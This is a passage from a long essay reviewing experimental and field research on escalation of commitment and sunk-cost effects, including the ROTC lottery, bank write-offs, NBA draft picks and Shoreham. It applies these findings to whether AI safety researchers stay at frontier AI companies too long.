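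It is also hard to tell whether the slanted ratings caused the extra investment. Students invested about 2 million more when the favorable reports were strong and about 2 million less when the unfavorable reports were strong, so they were using what they read. But a student already inclined to reinvest might both rate the supportive reports kindly and invest more, even if the ratings had no effect on the investment. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove the slant and see whether investment fell.

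Someone who justifies a past choice or gambles to escape a loss knows that things are going badly. Schultze and colleagues point out that a person who evaluates evidence with a bias does not know this, and continues because the prospects look good. Such a person would sincerely deny being defensive. A safety researcher could read all the criticism of her employer and still weigh it unfairly, for example by finding small faults in each critical article and overlooking similar faults in the company's reply.

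If preference is the cause, people who inherited an option they liked should back it as strongly as people who chose it, and both groups should do so after good news as well as bad. The 2025 replication is consistent with the prediction about good news, since its responsibility effect was at least as large after good results as after bad ones. If biased evaluation also plays a part, the responsibility effect should shrink when the evidence clearly supports one interpretation.

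### Reputation

People also have to justify their choices to others. In a 1979 role-playing experiment, Frederick Fox and Barry Staw had business students act as administrators whose policy was producing poor results. Some students learned that their jobs were insecure, and some that the policy had met strong resistance. Those who faced both pressures committed the most to the policy. A person with an insecure job may keep backing a failing policy because changing course in front of critics can look like admitting that the critics were right.

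The accounting researchers Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut showed in 1989 that a manager can have good selfish reasons to stick with a poor choice. In their model, managers differ in ability, which employers can't observe directly. A manager chooses a project and later learns privately that switching to another would be more profitable. Switching would reveal that the first choice was poor, and employers would take this as a sign of low ability and pay the manager less in future. If the pay cut outweighs the manager's share of the profit from switching, the manager stays with the first project.

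Suppose switching would save the company $1 million, and the manager's bonus is 1% of that, or $10,000. If switching would also damage her reputation and cost her $30,000 in later pay, she is $20,000 better off continuing, while the company bears almost the whole cost of the mistake. The model depends on her having bad news that her employers can't see, because otherwise continuing wouldn't hide the mistake from them.

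Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, tested whether observers reward people who escalate. They recruited 3,888 people for three experiments and analyzed answers from 2,620, after excluding those who failed comprehension checks on the instructions. The idea came from executives in the researchers' classes, who defended their own escalation by arguing that abandoning commitments is politically damaging, especially in diplomacy.

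In the first experiment, people read about a chief executive who had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. They rated the executive higher on integrity and benevolence if he finished the product than if he cut his losses. The difference in perceived ability was about half as large and not statistically significant. This reputational reward differs from the one in Kanodia's model, where managers continue in order to look competent.

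The second experiment used a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenters triple it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Senders first learned whether the receiver had chosen to finish or abandon the same kind of product. They sent an average of 60% of their money to escalators and 47% to the others, which Dorison and colleagues report as 29% more. (The receivers were fictitious, so their choices could not reflect any other difference between them.)

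A third experiment tested whether escalators deserved this trust. Participants chose whether to finish the product and then decided what share of the tripled money to return. Escalators returned 35% on average and the others 31%, which the researchers report as a 15% difference. Because participants chose for themselves whether to escalate, the result doesn't show that escalating makes people more trustworthy. More trustworthy people may be more inclined to stand by a decision.

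A rough calculation combining the averages from two experiments shows why escalation can benefit the person who escalates. For every dollar a sender starts with, an escalator receives about $1.80 after tripling and keeps $1.17, while someone who abandoned the product receives $1.41 and keeps $0.97. The escalator is about 20% better off, despite returning a larger share. Senders also do better with escalators, getting back about $1.05 for each dollar sent, compared with $0.93 from someone who quit. The calculation leaves out the cost of the failing product, which was imaginary. In a real company, the employer would pay that cost, while the manager would keep the benefit of being trusted.

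None of this proves that people escalate to gain trust. In the third experiment, half of the participants learned that the sender would see their choice, and they were no more likely to escalate than those whose choice stayed private (odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32). Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' standards so thoroughly that they follow them even when nobody is watching. That may be right, but it makes the reputation account much harder to tell apart from self-justification. The threat of a conference photograph in Schultze's experiment did not produce an unusually large responsibility effect either. The gap was about 1.4 million out of 20 million, compared with 2.8 million in the next experiment, which had no photograph.

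The sums in the trust game were also small, and the players met only once. Over several years, colleagues would see how the failing project turned out and might lose some trust in the person who kept it going.

Concern for reputation should give people less reason to keep backing a choice when their audience already knows the bad news or respects people who change their minds. Safety staff often know far more about their influence than outsiders do, because much of what happens inside a company is confidential. As in Kanodia's model, resigning could then reveal that joining had been a poor choice, although a researcher can usually give other reasons for leaving. Audiences may also disagree about what leaving means. Colleagues inside the company might see a resignation as disloyal, while friends who always doubted the influence premise might think better of the person for it. Concern for reputation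 could therefore keep one researcher in the job and lead another to quit.

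## Sunk costs and other causes: what the meta-analyses show

Meta-analyses find that people are more likely to continue with something if they have already spent money on it. The size of the effect varies a lot between experiments, and in many of them the money was imaginary and the project was also nearly finished. Safety staff have mostly spent years and effort, which researchers have studied much less.

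### Money spent and work completed

Howard Garland extended Arkes and Blumer's airline questionnaire in 1990. He told 407 students that they had already spent a given share of the $10 million budget, ranging from 10% to 90%, and their willingness to continue rose linearly with the amount spent.

Both studies varied money spent and progress made together. A company that had spent 90% of its budget had also completed 90% of the work, so students may have been reacting to how close the project was to being finished. Garland and Donald Conlon later tested this objection to Garland's experiment. *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (Conlon and Garland, 1993) uses two imaginary projects to show how easily spending and progress can diverge. One has cost $12 million, is in its third year and is half finished. The other has cost $200,000 and is a month from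 completion.

In their first experiment, 582 business students played the president of a company developing a sonar-scrambling material for submarines. Some learned that the company had spent $1 million, $5 million or $9 million of its $10 million budget, and some learned nothing about spending. Separately, some learned that the project was 10%, 50% or 90% complete. Everyone then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that they would approve the next $1 million.

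Students whose project was 90% complete put the chance at 72 on average, compared with 60 for students whose project was 10% complete. The amount spent made much less difference. The averages were 65 after $9 million and 62 after $1 million, a gap that could easily be random variation.

This design still had a flaw, because students who had spent more also had less left in the budget. In the second experiment, with 226 students, Conlon and Garland went back to Arkes and Blumer's original story and made sure that students who knew their budget always had $9 million left. They also varied responsibility, so that some students had made the first investment themselves and the others were newly hired consultants. Completion again had a clear effect, while neither money spent nor responsibility had a detectable one. Boehne and Paese (2000) describe later experiments by Conlon and Garland, whose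 participants included experienced bank managers. Completion mattered in every experiment, and sunk costs had virtually no effect.

People can use the amount already spent to estimate how much more a project will cost, so we can't conclude that sunk costs never mattered and that people simply like to finish things. If each percent of the work costs the same, a project that has spent $9 million to complete 10% of the work needs another $81 million. The table adds this calculation to the averages from the second experiment.

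| Spent so far | Work complete | Cost to finish at the same rate | Average chance of approving the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $9 million | 40 |
| $9 million | 10% | $81 million | 39 |
| $1 million | 90% | $0.1 million | 59 |
| $9 million | 90% | $1 million | 58 |

Someone who cared only about future costs should much prefer the first project to the second, yet students rated them about equally. Perhaps they didn't work out the future costs, or perhaps some did, but their reluctance to waste $9 million cancelled out the bad news about costs. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it shows that completion matters but doesn't rule out an effect of sunk costs.

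The same calculation makes the completion effect look more reasonable. A project that is 90% complete is usually a better investment because so little of the cost remains. Conlon and Garland suspect a less sensible reason, that finishing the project gradually replaces making money as the goal. They found a similar completion effect whether the competitor's product was better or worse, so people wanted to finish even without bad news.

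A career in AI safety is never obviously 90% complete. But a researcher who expects very powerful AI within two years may feel, after four years at a company, that most of the wait is over and that leaving now would mean missing what the job was for. That feeling could come from a reluctance to abandon something almost finished, but it could also be a good reason to stay if the company really is about to make its most important decisions.

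### Time, effort and other people's costs

Until recently, some evidence suggested that people treat time differently from money. In experiments published in 2001, Dilip Soman found a sunk cost effect for money but almost none for time. He suggested that people find it harder to keep accounts of time because they can't store or replace it, can't add it up as easily, and don't routinely track it.

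In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated three of his experiments online with Americans whose average age was 44. Of the 1,348 people who started, 821 passed all the checks, and including the others did not change the conclusions. The study was a registered report, meaning reviewers accepted the plan before anyone had seen the results.

One of the experiments asked people to choose between projects. Some had already put money or time into one of them, and others had not. The researchers measured the effect with phi, which here runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. For money, Soman had found 0.32 and the replication found 0.23. For time, he had found 0.02 and the replication found 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.42.

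If half of all participants chose the project, an effect of 0.32 would mean that about 66% of those who had already spent time on it chose it, compared with about 34% of those who hadn't. This is a big difference, given that the time spent was imaginary and described in only a few sentences.

In another of the experiments, people had tickets for two events, one of which had taken more money or time to get. As in Soman's original, people who had spent money chose differently from people who had spent time, although the gap was smaller (a phi of 0.38 instead of 0.61). People may notice whether they have spent time on something but be less sensitive to how much, which would reconcile the two results. If so, having spent years at a company might influence a safety researcher, but it might matter little whether it was four years or six.

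However, jobs make time unusually easy to count, because résumés list years of service and equity vests over months. Under Soman's theory, people who track time this way should show a stronger sunk-cost effect for time. In his original study, teaching students to think about time in economic terms did strengthen the effect. Petrov's team found no such change, but their participants read a short passage instead of taking a class.

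The evidence on mental effort is less consistent. In a 2009 experiment, people were more likely to stick with a product if choosing it had taken more thought, but a series of direct replications failed. *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026) used a different task. Volunteers decided whether to take on "projects", which required solving arithmetic problems in a few seconds. Each project had a stated 40%, 50% or 60% chance of earning a reward, whether or not the answer was right. Some projects ended after one problem. Others needed a second, and people saw its difficulty and the new odds before deciding whether to continue.

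The researchers compared these second decisions with decisions about fresh projects. Their published figures imply that a typical person in the laboratory experiment (36 participants) would accept a fresh project with even odds about 75% of the time but continue one they had already started about 93% of the time. In the online experiment (89 participants), the figures were about 62% and 93%. People were more willing to continue after solving a hard problem than after solving an easier one, but only when the next problem was also hard.

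Those are very large effects, but sunk effort may not explain all of them. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that people who had worked on a project had also spent more time on it. There is also a selection problem, because people reached a second decision only if they had accepted the project and, in the main analysis, had solved the first problem correctly. Someone who is bored or bad at arithmetic turns down more projects and so makes fewer second decisions. Anyone who has just accepted a hard problem is probably more willing than most to accept hard problems. The statistical model accounted for differences in people's overall willingness, but not for differences in how much they minded difficulty or for changes in mood during the session. A cleaner design would require everyone to do the first problem.

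Christopher Olivola reported in 2018 that people also honor sunk costs that someone else has incurred, which fits the many outsiders in Arkes and Blumer's study who told Acme to finish its plane. A safety researcher might therefore feel bound by a donor's money or a colleague's years of work. Escalation research usually treats people who inherited a decision as a neutral comparison group, but this finding gives reason to doubt that they are entirely neutral. The sunk cost effect may be weaker when continuing would harm other people, as it was in two of three vignette experiments on that question. Past investment might therefore have less influence on researchers who have come to believe that their employer is making the world less safe.

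### What the reviews find

A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them, usually giving larger studies more weight. The main one on escalation as a whole, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), reviewed more than 160 studies. It grouped them by the cause each examined and compared how well the competing theories did. It found strong evidence that people who have already spent money and time escalate more, and also that several distinct causes contribute. PMI's *The psychology of project termination*, written for project managers, notes that researchers have focused mostly on three of those causes: sunk costs, self-justification and project completion.

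Averaging many experiments in a meta-analysis reduces chance errors but doesn't correct a flaw that the experiments share. If spending and completion rise together in most sunk cost experiments, the average effect will reflect both, however many studies are included.

Wang and Keil (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation*, pooled 20 experiments on sunk costs alone. They found a large effect, conventionally a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, and it was stronger when the imaginary project involved information technology. A later version of the review, *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, suggests this is because nobody can see how much of a piece of software is finished, so managers tend to believe for a long time that it is 90% complete. If so, part of what looks like a sunk cost effect would come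 from the belief that the work is almost done. The review also cites Garland's 1990 experiment as an example of this research, and Garland himself later identified this problem with it.

Influence at a company is at least as hard to see as progress on software. A safety researcher can believe for years that one more promotion or good paper will bring influence, and no test would show whether they are right.

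The table puts the experiments described above on a common scale. The first four rows show differences in the stated chance of approving more money, and the rest show approximate differences in the share of people or decisions favoring continuing. The values of *d*, the difference measured in standard deviations, are converted from the published figures.

| Experiment | Comparison | Difference, in points out of 100 | *d* |
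|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Garland, experiment 1 | 90% or 10% complete | 12.6 | 0.49 |
| Conlon and Garland, experiment 1 | $9 million or $1 million spent | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| Conlon and Garland, experiment 2 | 90% or 10% complete | 18.9 | 0.72 |
| Conlon and Garland, experiment 2 | $9 million or $1 million spent | −1.2 | −0.05 |
| Petrov and colleagues | Money spent or none | about 23 | 0.47 |
| Petrov and colleagues | Time spent or none | about 32 | 0.68 |
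| Bogdanov and colleagues, laboratory | Some effort spent or none | about 18 | not comparable |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, online | Some effort spent or none | about 30 | not comparable |

Conlon and Garland's estimates for money are near zero, but their margin of error is six or seven points, so they don't rule out a modest effect. Conlon and Garland also compared spending a lot with spending a little, whereas Petrov's team compared spending some with spending none. People might react to having spent anything at all but care little about the amount, in which case both sets of results would be correct.

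Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, argue that earlier reviews mixed two kinds of decision. They sorted 98 effect sizes from studies published between 1976 and 2013 by kind. In a progress decision, such as whether to finish the plane, people must invest more or lose the whole benefit. In a utilization decision, they have already paid in full and choose whether to use what they bought. Arkes and Blumer's students faced a utilization decision when they imagined having paid for two ski trips on the same weekend. Many picked the more expensive trip, although they were told they would enjoy the cheaper one more.

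Roth and colleagues found clear evidence of a sunk cost effect, but its size and the factors that changed it depended on the kind of decision. In utilization decisions, the effect weakened as time passed after the payment. They explain these decisions using economist Richard Thaler's proposal that people open a mental account when they pay for something and dislike closing it at a loss. As time passes, the payment matters less to them, so closing the account hurts less. In one study they reviewed, people who had paid a higher membership fee rented more, but gradually wrote the fee off.

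The picture is less clear for progress decisions. In Staw and Fox's 1977 study, the third investment was larger than the second.

Staying in a job has features of both kinds of decision. Staying in the hope of influencing a company is a progress decision, since a researcher has to put in more years to get anything from the earlier ones. Staying to use skills that took years to learn is closer to a utilization decision, because the researcher already has the skills and can benefit from them straight away. The sacrifices a researcher made to join, such as moving to another city or giving up an academic post, might therefore affect them less over time, while the hope of influencing the company continues to keep them in the job.

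Sleesman and colleagues (2018) reviewed escalation in groups and organizations as well as individuals. Berente, Salge and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Project Escalation*, compared 15 published cases of large information system projects that ran into trouble. They concluded that decision-makers use different justifications at different stages, all of which their organization regards as legitimate. A project can therefore continue after the original reason for it no longer applies. Similarly, a safety researcher might join a company to influence it, stay for the research, and later stay because the team needs them. Each reason might be sincere, and even good, but none would show that the original plan had worked.

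Desai and Chulkov also call their paper, *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, a meta-analysis, but it combines theories. They arrive at two models, one in which escalation is irrational and one in which it is rational. Having both is useful because you can't tell from a pooled effect size which model applies to a particular case.

### How far to trust the averages

Journals tend to prefer positive results, which can considerably inflate the average published effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and many teams test it, each with two groups of 50 people. Only about one team in six will get a statistically significant result in the expected direction. If journals publish only those results, the average published effect will be about 0.5 standard deviations.

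The effects Soman had found were smaller or absent in Petrov's replication, as one would expect if this had happened. But one result changed in the opposite direction, from almost no effect of time to a substantial one. Soman's version of that experiment had 206 people across four conditions, and small studies can miss real effects as well as exaggerate them.

Even an unbiased average may be a poor guide to a particular situation. Wang and Keil found that results varied more between experiments than chance differences between participants could explain, so the experiments were measuring effects of different sizes. For example, if true effects averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3 across situations, the effect would be close to zero in some situations and about twice the average in others. Nobody has measured the effect for careers at frontier AI companies.

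Another concern is that so many of the participants were students. Roth and colleagues found that the sunk cost effect is particularly strong in students and in young people generally, so averages from student samples probably overstate it for older professionals. But Petrov's participants, who were mostly well past college age, also showed the effect.

Many AI safety staff have heard of the sunk cost fallacy, but that may not protect them from it. Roth and colleagues did not find that familiarity with economic decisions reliably helps. In one study they cite, bank employees with economic training still let the cost of a vacation influence them. In another, accountants and MBA students made better decisions than psychology students about a real estate project. A 1990 study by Garland and others found no sunk cost effect among people who knew the setting of the decision well, and Conlon and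 Garland cite it as a case in which the bad news clearly predicted poor returns. Knowing the field and getting clear evidence may protect people better than knowing about the fallacy. Safety staff know their field, but evidence about their influence is rarely that clear.

The largest doubt is whether people do what they say they would do. Roth and colleagues describe several studies of real choices. In a computer game with a limited budget, players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, and they mostly ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. In a large field experiment in Zambia, researchers sold households a water-purifying solution at different prices and found no evidence that those who paid more used it more. But a card game with differently priced cards did produce a sunk cost effect.

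Firms also seem to respond to sunk costs when a great deal of money is involved. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* describes research by Marius Guenzel on acquisitions that companies paid for with a fixed number of their own shares. The dollar price depended on the share price when the deal closed, so it could change after the two sides had agreed. In a sample of 558 observations, the final price was related to whether the company later sold the business, although under standard economic theory the two should be unrelated.

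In the most direct comparison, Negrini and colleagues (2020) gave participants both hypothetical scenarios and a task with real stakes. People showed the usual effect in the scenarios, where they were more willing to continue when they had spent more, but the reverse effect in the task. Because the same people did both, the reversal can't be due to a difference between students and professionals, or between careful and careless participants.

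The actual cause is harder to identify. Written stories and investment tasks differ in many ways besides the stakes, and in the poker experiments described earlier, which also used real money, players stuck with bad hands they had chosen. A large loss may make some people cautious, or they may take it as a sign that the next investment will be expensive too. A safety researcher could likewise decide after several frustrating years that they have given the company enough, so sunk costs could make them more likely to leave. The experiments so far don't show whether this reaction is more common than escalation when someone's own career is at stake.

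## Evidence from people who joined, hired, lent or invested

Most people in those experiments had nothing of their own at stake. Field studies have looked at people who had actually joined, hired, lent or built something and then got news about how it was going. The study closest to the position of safety staff is about young men who joined a military training program and then lost their main reason for being in it. Many of those who were free to leave did. Among those who had signed a contract, the men who had lost that reason liked the program more than the men who still had it. In the other studies, people favored their own earlier choices, but some of that favoritism may have come from honest differences of opinion.

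### Cadets who turned out not to need the program

During the Vietnam War, many American students joined the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains future army officers while they study, because it kept them out of the draft. In December 1969 the government held a lottery that gave every birthday a number, and the army would call up men with low numbers first. A student who had joined to avoid the draft and then drew a high number turned out not to need ROTC for that purpose.

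In *The Attitudinal and Behavioral Consequences of Changing a Major Organizational Reward*, Staw (1973) used the lottery as a natural experiment on cadets at four Illinois universities. The lottery assigned numbers at random, so cadets with high and low numbers should have been alike in other respects. Staw published the results as a journal article the following year.

Cadets rated avoiding the draft as more important than any of seven other reasons for joining, including a military career and financial help. They gave these ratings after the lottery, which may have affected their memories, but other students' choices also suggest that the draft was a major reason to join. Of 80 students who joined ROTC already knowing their lottery numbers, 51 had numbers in the third most likely to be drafted and only 4 had numbers in the safest third.

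Before the lottery, some cadets had signed a contract to finish the program and to serve as reserve officers if the army wanted them. The others could drop out, and the table shows how many did. It also shows how satisfied the contracted cadets at three of the universities were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Draft number | Risk of the draft | Cadets without a contract who left | Average satisfaction of contracted cadets |
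|---|---|---|---|
| 1–122 | Highest | 44 of 128 (34.4%) | 2.85 |
| 123–244 | Uncertain | 45 of 103 (43.7%) | 3.11 |
| 245–366 | Lowest | 72 of 115 (62.6%) | 3.47 |

Among cadets who were free to leave, those with safe draft numbers were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with dangerous ones, as ordinary self-interest would predict. Still, 43 of the 115 stayed after their main reason had gone. Some of them may have been escalating, but ROTC also offered training, money and a possible career, so cadets who valued those had good reason to stay.

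Among contracted cadets the pattern reversed, and those who no longer needed ROTC liked it most. The gap between the thirds safest and least safe from the draft is about two thirds of a standard deviation. Because only 74 cadets answered, the margin of error is about half a standard deviation either way. They answered at least nine months after their lottery, so this was more than a passing mood. Staw attributes it to cognitive dissonance. A cadet who can't get out of weekly drills and later army service, and gets nothing he needs in return, can still decide that he likes ROTC.

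In the first full semester after the lottery, contracted cadets with safe numbers also got better grades in their military courses, 0.61 standard deviations above those with the lowest numbers. This is the study's closest result to escalation, because these cadets seem to have put more effort into something they had less reason to do. Their grades in other university courses were no better, so they don't seem to have been stronger students in general. But among the 51 cadets with records from before the lottery, the same group was already 0.24 standard deviations ahead in military courses. That lead could easily be chance, but subtracting it removes a good part of the effect, and the advantage nearly vanished in the third semester.

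The comparison between bound and free cadets is incomplete because Staw did not analyze the satisfaction or grades of cadets without a contract. So many of those with safe numbers had left that the ones who remained were probably the ones who liked the program. A survey of the safety staff still working at an AI company would have the same problem. Staw also excluded the contracted cadets at the university's main campus in Urbana, where men with safe numbers had managed to leave despite their contracts. That was sensible, but he could only decide to do it after seeing who had left.

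Nobody measured satisfaction before the lottery either. The cadets with dangerous numbers may have come to like ROTC less, because they now saw it as something they had to put up with to stay out of Vietnam, while those with safe numbers liked it no more than before. Relief at a safe number might also have made everything seem better, though the news was also disappointing for a cadet who had already committed himself to serve.

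Most safety staff can resign, which makes them more like the cadets without a contract. Unvested equity makes leaving expensive, as a weak contract might, but dissonance theory predicts that it should reduce people's need to talk themselves into loving the job. People change their attitudes when they lack an outside reason for what they are doing, and a large block of shares gives them one. A researcher who can say "I'm staying until my shares vest" has no need to believe that the job is also reducing risk.

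### Supervisors, founders and bankers

In 1988 F. David Schoorman reported on supervisors who rated the performance of employees they had or had not wanted to hire. The ratings depended on whether the supervisor had hired the employee. *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment* (Camerer and Weber, 1998) lists the study as one of only four field studies that went beyond single cases and found evidence of harmful escalation.

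They object that supervisors hire people they think highly of. Suppose two supervisors score a new employee's likely ability out of 100. The one who hired her expects 80, the other expects 60, and each year she does work worth 60. If both give their first impression as much weight as one year of work, the first supervisor will rate her 70 after a year, 67 after two and 65 after three, while the second stays at 60. Their ratings still differ after three years because they began with different opinions, not because either is defending a decision.

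Laboratory studies remove some of this difficulty because the employees are invented, so nobody can have private knowledge of them. Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) had 298 business students review two years of performance data on a promoted employee. Students who had picked that employee from three candidates rated the work more favorably than students who heard that someone else had made the choice. But some students in the second group would presumably have picked one of the other two candidates, so prior preference could explain the difference, as it could in Staw's two-division case.

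The bias can also work against people a manager has rejected. In the laboratory study *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, some managers ended up in charge of employees they had explicitly decided not to hire. In all four versions of the experiment, managers either favored the employees they had hired or marked down those they had not. Critics of the influence premise could show a similar bias. A researcher who turned down a job at a frontier AI company, and told friends why, also has a decision to defend and may be too quick to conclude that the people who took such jobs achieved nothing.

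A 1993 study by McCarthy, Schoorman and Cooper, also on Camerer and Weber's list, found that entrepreneurs who had started their businesses invested more in them than those who had bought theirs. Again, founders probably have an unusually high opinion of their businesses. Buyers may also choose businesses that already work and need less money, so the two groups might not face the same decision.

Banks give a cleaner test in one respect, because loans stay on the books after the people who approved them leave. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. They tracked provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to lose, and write-offs, the bad loans it removes from its accounts. Turnover among senior executives predicted both. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which counts against the simplest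 alternative explanation, that banks admitted the losses first and then removed the managers.

This fits the responsibility effect well, because the old executives would have to admit their own mistake and the new ones would not. But new managers also have a reason to write off loans in their first year. They can blame the last manager for the losses, and they will look better later if some of the borrowers pay after all. New executives may also have a lower opinion of loans they would never have made, which is how Camerer and Weber explain the result. Or a bank's board might decide to clean up the accounts and bring in new people to do it, in which case one decision would have caused both the turnover and the write-offs.

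Data on what happened to the loans would separate these explanations. The old executives were too hopeful if borrowers defaulted at about the rate the new executives expected, but the new executives were too gloomy if many of those borrowers repaid. Without that data, the study is good evidence that a change of managers changes how a bank judges its loans, and weaker evidence that it was the departing managers who misjudged them.

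### Draft picks in basketball

A professional basketball team gets far better feedback than a bank, because anyone can look up how a player performed in any game. Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. An early pick is valuable and the team can't get it back, so a player's place in the draft roughly measures what the team gave up to get him.

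In *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, Staw and Hoang (1995) studied players drafted from 1980 to 1986. They found that teams gave earlier picks more playing time and kept them longer, after allowing for performance on court, injuries, trades and position. For each place later in the draft, a player got 23 fewer minutes in his second season and 14 fewer in his fifth. A player picked thirtieth would therefore play about 460 fewer minutes in his second season than an equally productive player picked tenth, or five to six fewer minutes per game over an 82-game season.

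Draft position may contain information about a player that last season's statistics lack, in which case a coach is right to use it. Weak teams also choose first, so an early pick often joins a team that has no better player to put on court. Camerer and Weber collected data on 229 players drafted from 1986 to 1991 to test these and other explanations, and they expected the effect of draft position to disappear.

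They first repeated Staw and Hoang's analysis and got nearly the same answer. They then controlled for, among other things, the quality of each player's substitutes and a scout's ranking of the players from before the draft. Draft position still affected playing time, but the effect faded sooner. Next they predicted ten aspects of a player's performance, such as points, assists and turnovers per minute, from his earlier seasons, his substitutes and his draft position. Then they checked whether draft position still predicted playing time after controlling for this predicted performance. The predicted performance should already include whatever draft position reveals about ability, so any remaining effect looks more like favoritism.

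| Analysis | Minutes lost per draft place, second season | Fifth season | Seasons with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw and Hoang | 23 | 14 | Second to fifth |
| Camerer and Weber, same method | 22 | 11 | Second to fifth |
| Camerer and Weber, two steps | 14 | 2 | Second and third |

About 60% of the effect survived in the second season and less than 20% in the fifth. Camerer and Weber conclude that the earlier results exaggerated the effect's size and persistence by roughly a factor of two. They had expected to find no effect, so the one that remained is more convincing than if they had been trying to confirm the theory.

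Camerer and Weber still don't claim to know what causes the effect. Their method assumes that teams correctly judge how much draft position says about ability. A team that changes its mind slowly, or overrates all its picks, would produce the same numbers without caring how early a pick it had used. The draft may make overrating more likely, because the team that picks a player is often the one that overrates him most. Coaches may also play early picks more in their first seasons to find out how good they are. Camerer and Weber wanted to test whether teams play early picks to please fans, but their best measure, the price of players' trading cards, hardly varied except for a few stars.

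One of Camerer and Weber's tests points away from sunk costs. If a team favors a player because of what it gave up to draft him, a new team that trades for him should not care where he was picked. Camerer and Weber therefore checked whether draft position mattered less after a trade. They report that this variable, along with two others, was generally insignificant or did not help to explain the effect. By their reasoning, draft position may carry real information that the new team uses too. The result could also mean that too few players were traded to detect a real difference.

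Later studies of the NBA reached a different conclusion. *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?* (Leeds, Leeds and Motomura, 2013) looked for jumps in playing time at points where a team's commitment changes sharply, such as between the last picks of the first round and the first picks of the second. Players on either side of that line should be about equally good. The study found that which side a player fell on had little or no effect on his playing time. The design is strong for players near the line, but it doesn't test whether teams give extra playing time to the very first picks, for whom they have given up the most.

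Research on salaries found a different result again. University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) describes a study in which better-paid players got slightly more playing time than lower-paid players who performed equally well. One of the researchers suspected that teams didn't want to look wasteful by leaving expensive players on the bench. But teams also pay more for players they think are better, including in ways the statistics don't capture, so salary has the same weakness as draft position.

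Together, the basketball studies suggest that sunk costs have little or no effect on people who get constant, public feedback about their choices. Safety staff get much worse feedback. Camerer and Weber thought harmful escalation required ambiguity and were surprised to find such escalation in the NBA, so the effect might well be larger where results are harder to judge.

### Expo 86 and Shoreham

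One or two people can reverse a decision about playing time before the next game. Large projects are harder to stop, and Jerry Ross and Barry Staw used two of them to argue that the reasons for continuing change over the years.

British Columbia held a world's fair in Vancouver in 1986. According to *Expo 86* (1986), the projected loss rose from $6 million in 1978 to more than $300 million in 1985, and the provincial government kept supporting the fair throughout. In *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, Ross and Staw (1993) followed the rising costs of the Shoreham nuclear plant over the 23 years after the Long Island Lighting Company announced it in 1966.

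On their account, a project starts for reasons to do with the project itself, such as good forecasts, and early losses are expected. When the news gets worse, psychological causes come in, as the people who approved the project defend their judgment and read the reports in its favor. Social causes follow once they have promised results in public and would lose face by stopping. The last causes are organizational. Jobs, contracts, political alliances and perhaps the company's finances depend on the project, so it would continue even if the people who started it changed their minds or left.

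If that is right, bringing in new executives, which seemed to work in the California banks, would have come too late at Shoreham. The utility had sunk billions into one plant and couldn't treat it as somebody else's mistake, the way a new bank executive can with a predecessor's loan. It gave up the plant only after negotiating an agreement with New York State.

The main rival explanation is that continuing was cheaper than stopping. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, built a model based on Expo 86 and drew attention to costs that arise only if a project stops. Suppose a fair needs another $100 million and will bring in $60 million, while canceling it would cost $50 million in broken contracts and compensation. Finishing would lose $40 million and canceling $50 million, so the government should finish the fair even though it will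 lose money. Vancouver's fair was also part of a plan to renew the city, so its deficit didn't include some of the benefits the province hoped to get.

Two cases are too few to show how common the sequence is, and Ross and Staw chose projects that had become notorious for their costs. A better test of whether the causes occur in this order would also include projects that looked just as bad halfway through but recovered or were stopped early. The two cases do show that a single explanation is unlikely to account for a commitment that lasts for decades.

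A career can follow a similar path on a smaller scale. A researcher might join an AI company because she thinks she has a good chance of influencing it, and after a first defeat tell herself that the next argument will go better. Some years later, friends and colleagues know her as someone who believes in working from the inside. She may also run a team whose members joined because of her, and have a visa that depends on her employer. She could then conclude that she was wrong about her chance of influence and still find it hard to leave.

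### How far these studies carry over to staying in a job

These people resemble safety staff more than the students in Staw's experiment did, because most of them had made a real choice, lived with it for months or years and had something to lose. But only the cadets were deciding whether to stay in an organization themselves. The supervisors and coaches were judging other people, and when a banker or a provincial minister stuck with a decision too long, others bore most of the loss. A researcher who stays too long in the wrong job loses years of her own working life, which should make her more careful.

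The cadets' news was also clearer than evidence about a safety researcher's influence usually is. A draft number was public, arrived on a known day and was hard to dispute. It didn't reflect badly on the cadet's judgment, because joining ROTC had been a reasonable precaution when nobody knew the numbers. Evidence about influence may suggest that the researcher was wrong to join. Safety researchers therefore have more room and more motive to explain the news away, so a smaller share of them might leave when their original reason for joining fails. None of these studies shows how much smaller that share would be.

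Ross and Staw's cases and the bank study also lack a record of what individuals believed at each point. That record matters because, as the ratings and basketball studies showed, people who start with different opinions can look exactly like people defending a mistake. To find escalation among safety staff, a researcher would need to ask them when they join how much influence they expect to have and how likely they think it is, then ask again as evidence comes in. The researcher would also need to put the same questions to people who turned down similar jobs. If both groups moved toward the same answer at about the same speed, the staff who stayed would probably just have started out more hopeful.

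## When continuing after bad news is the right choice

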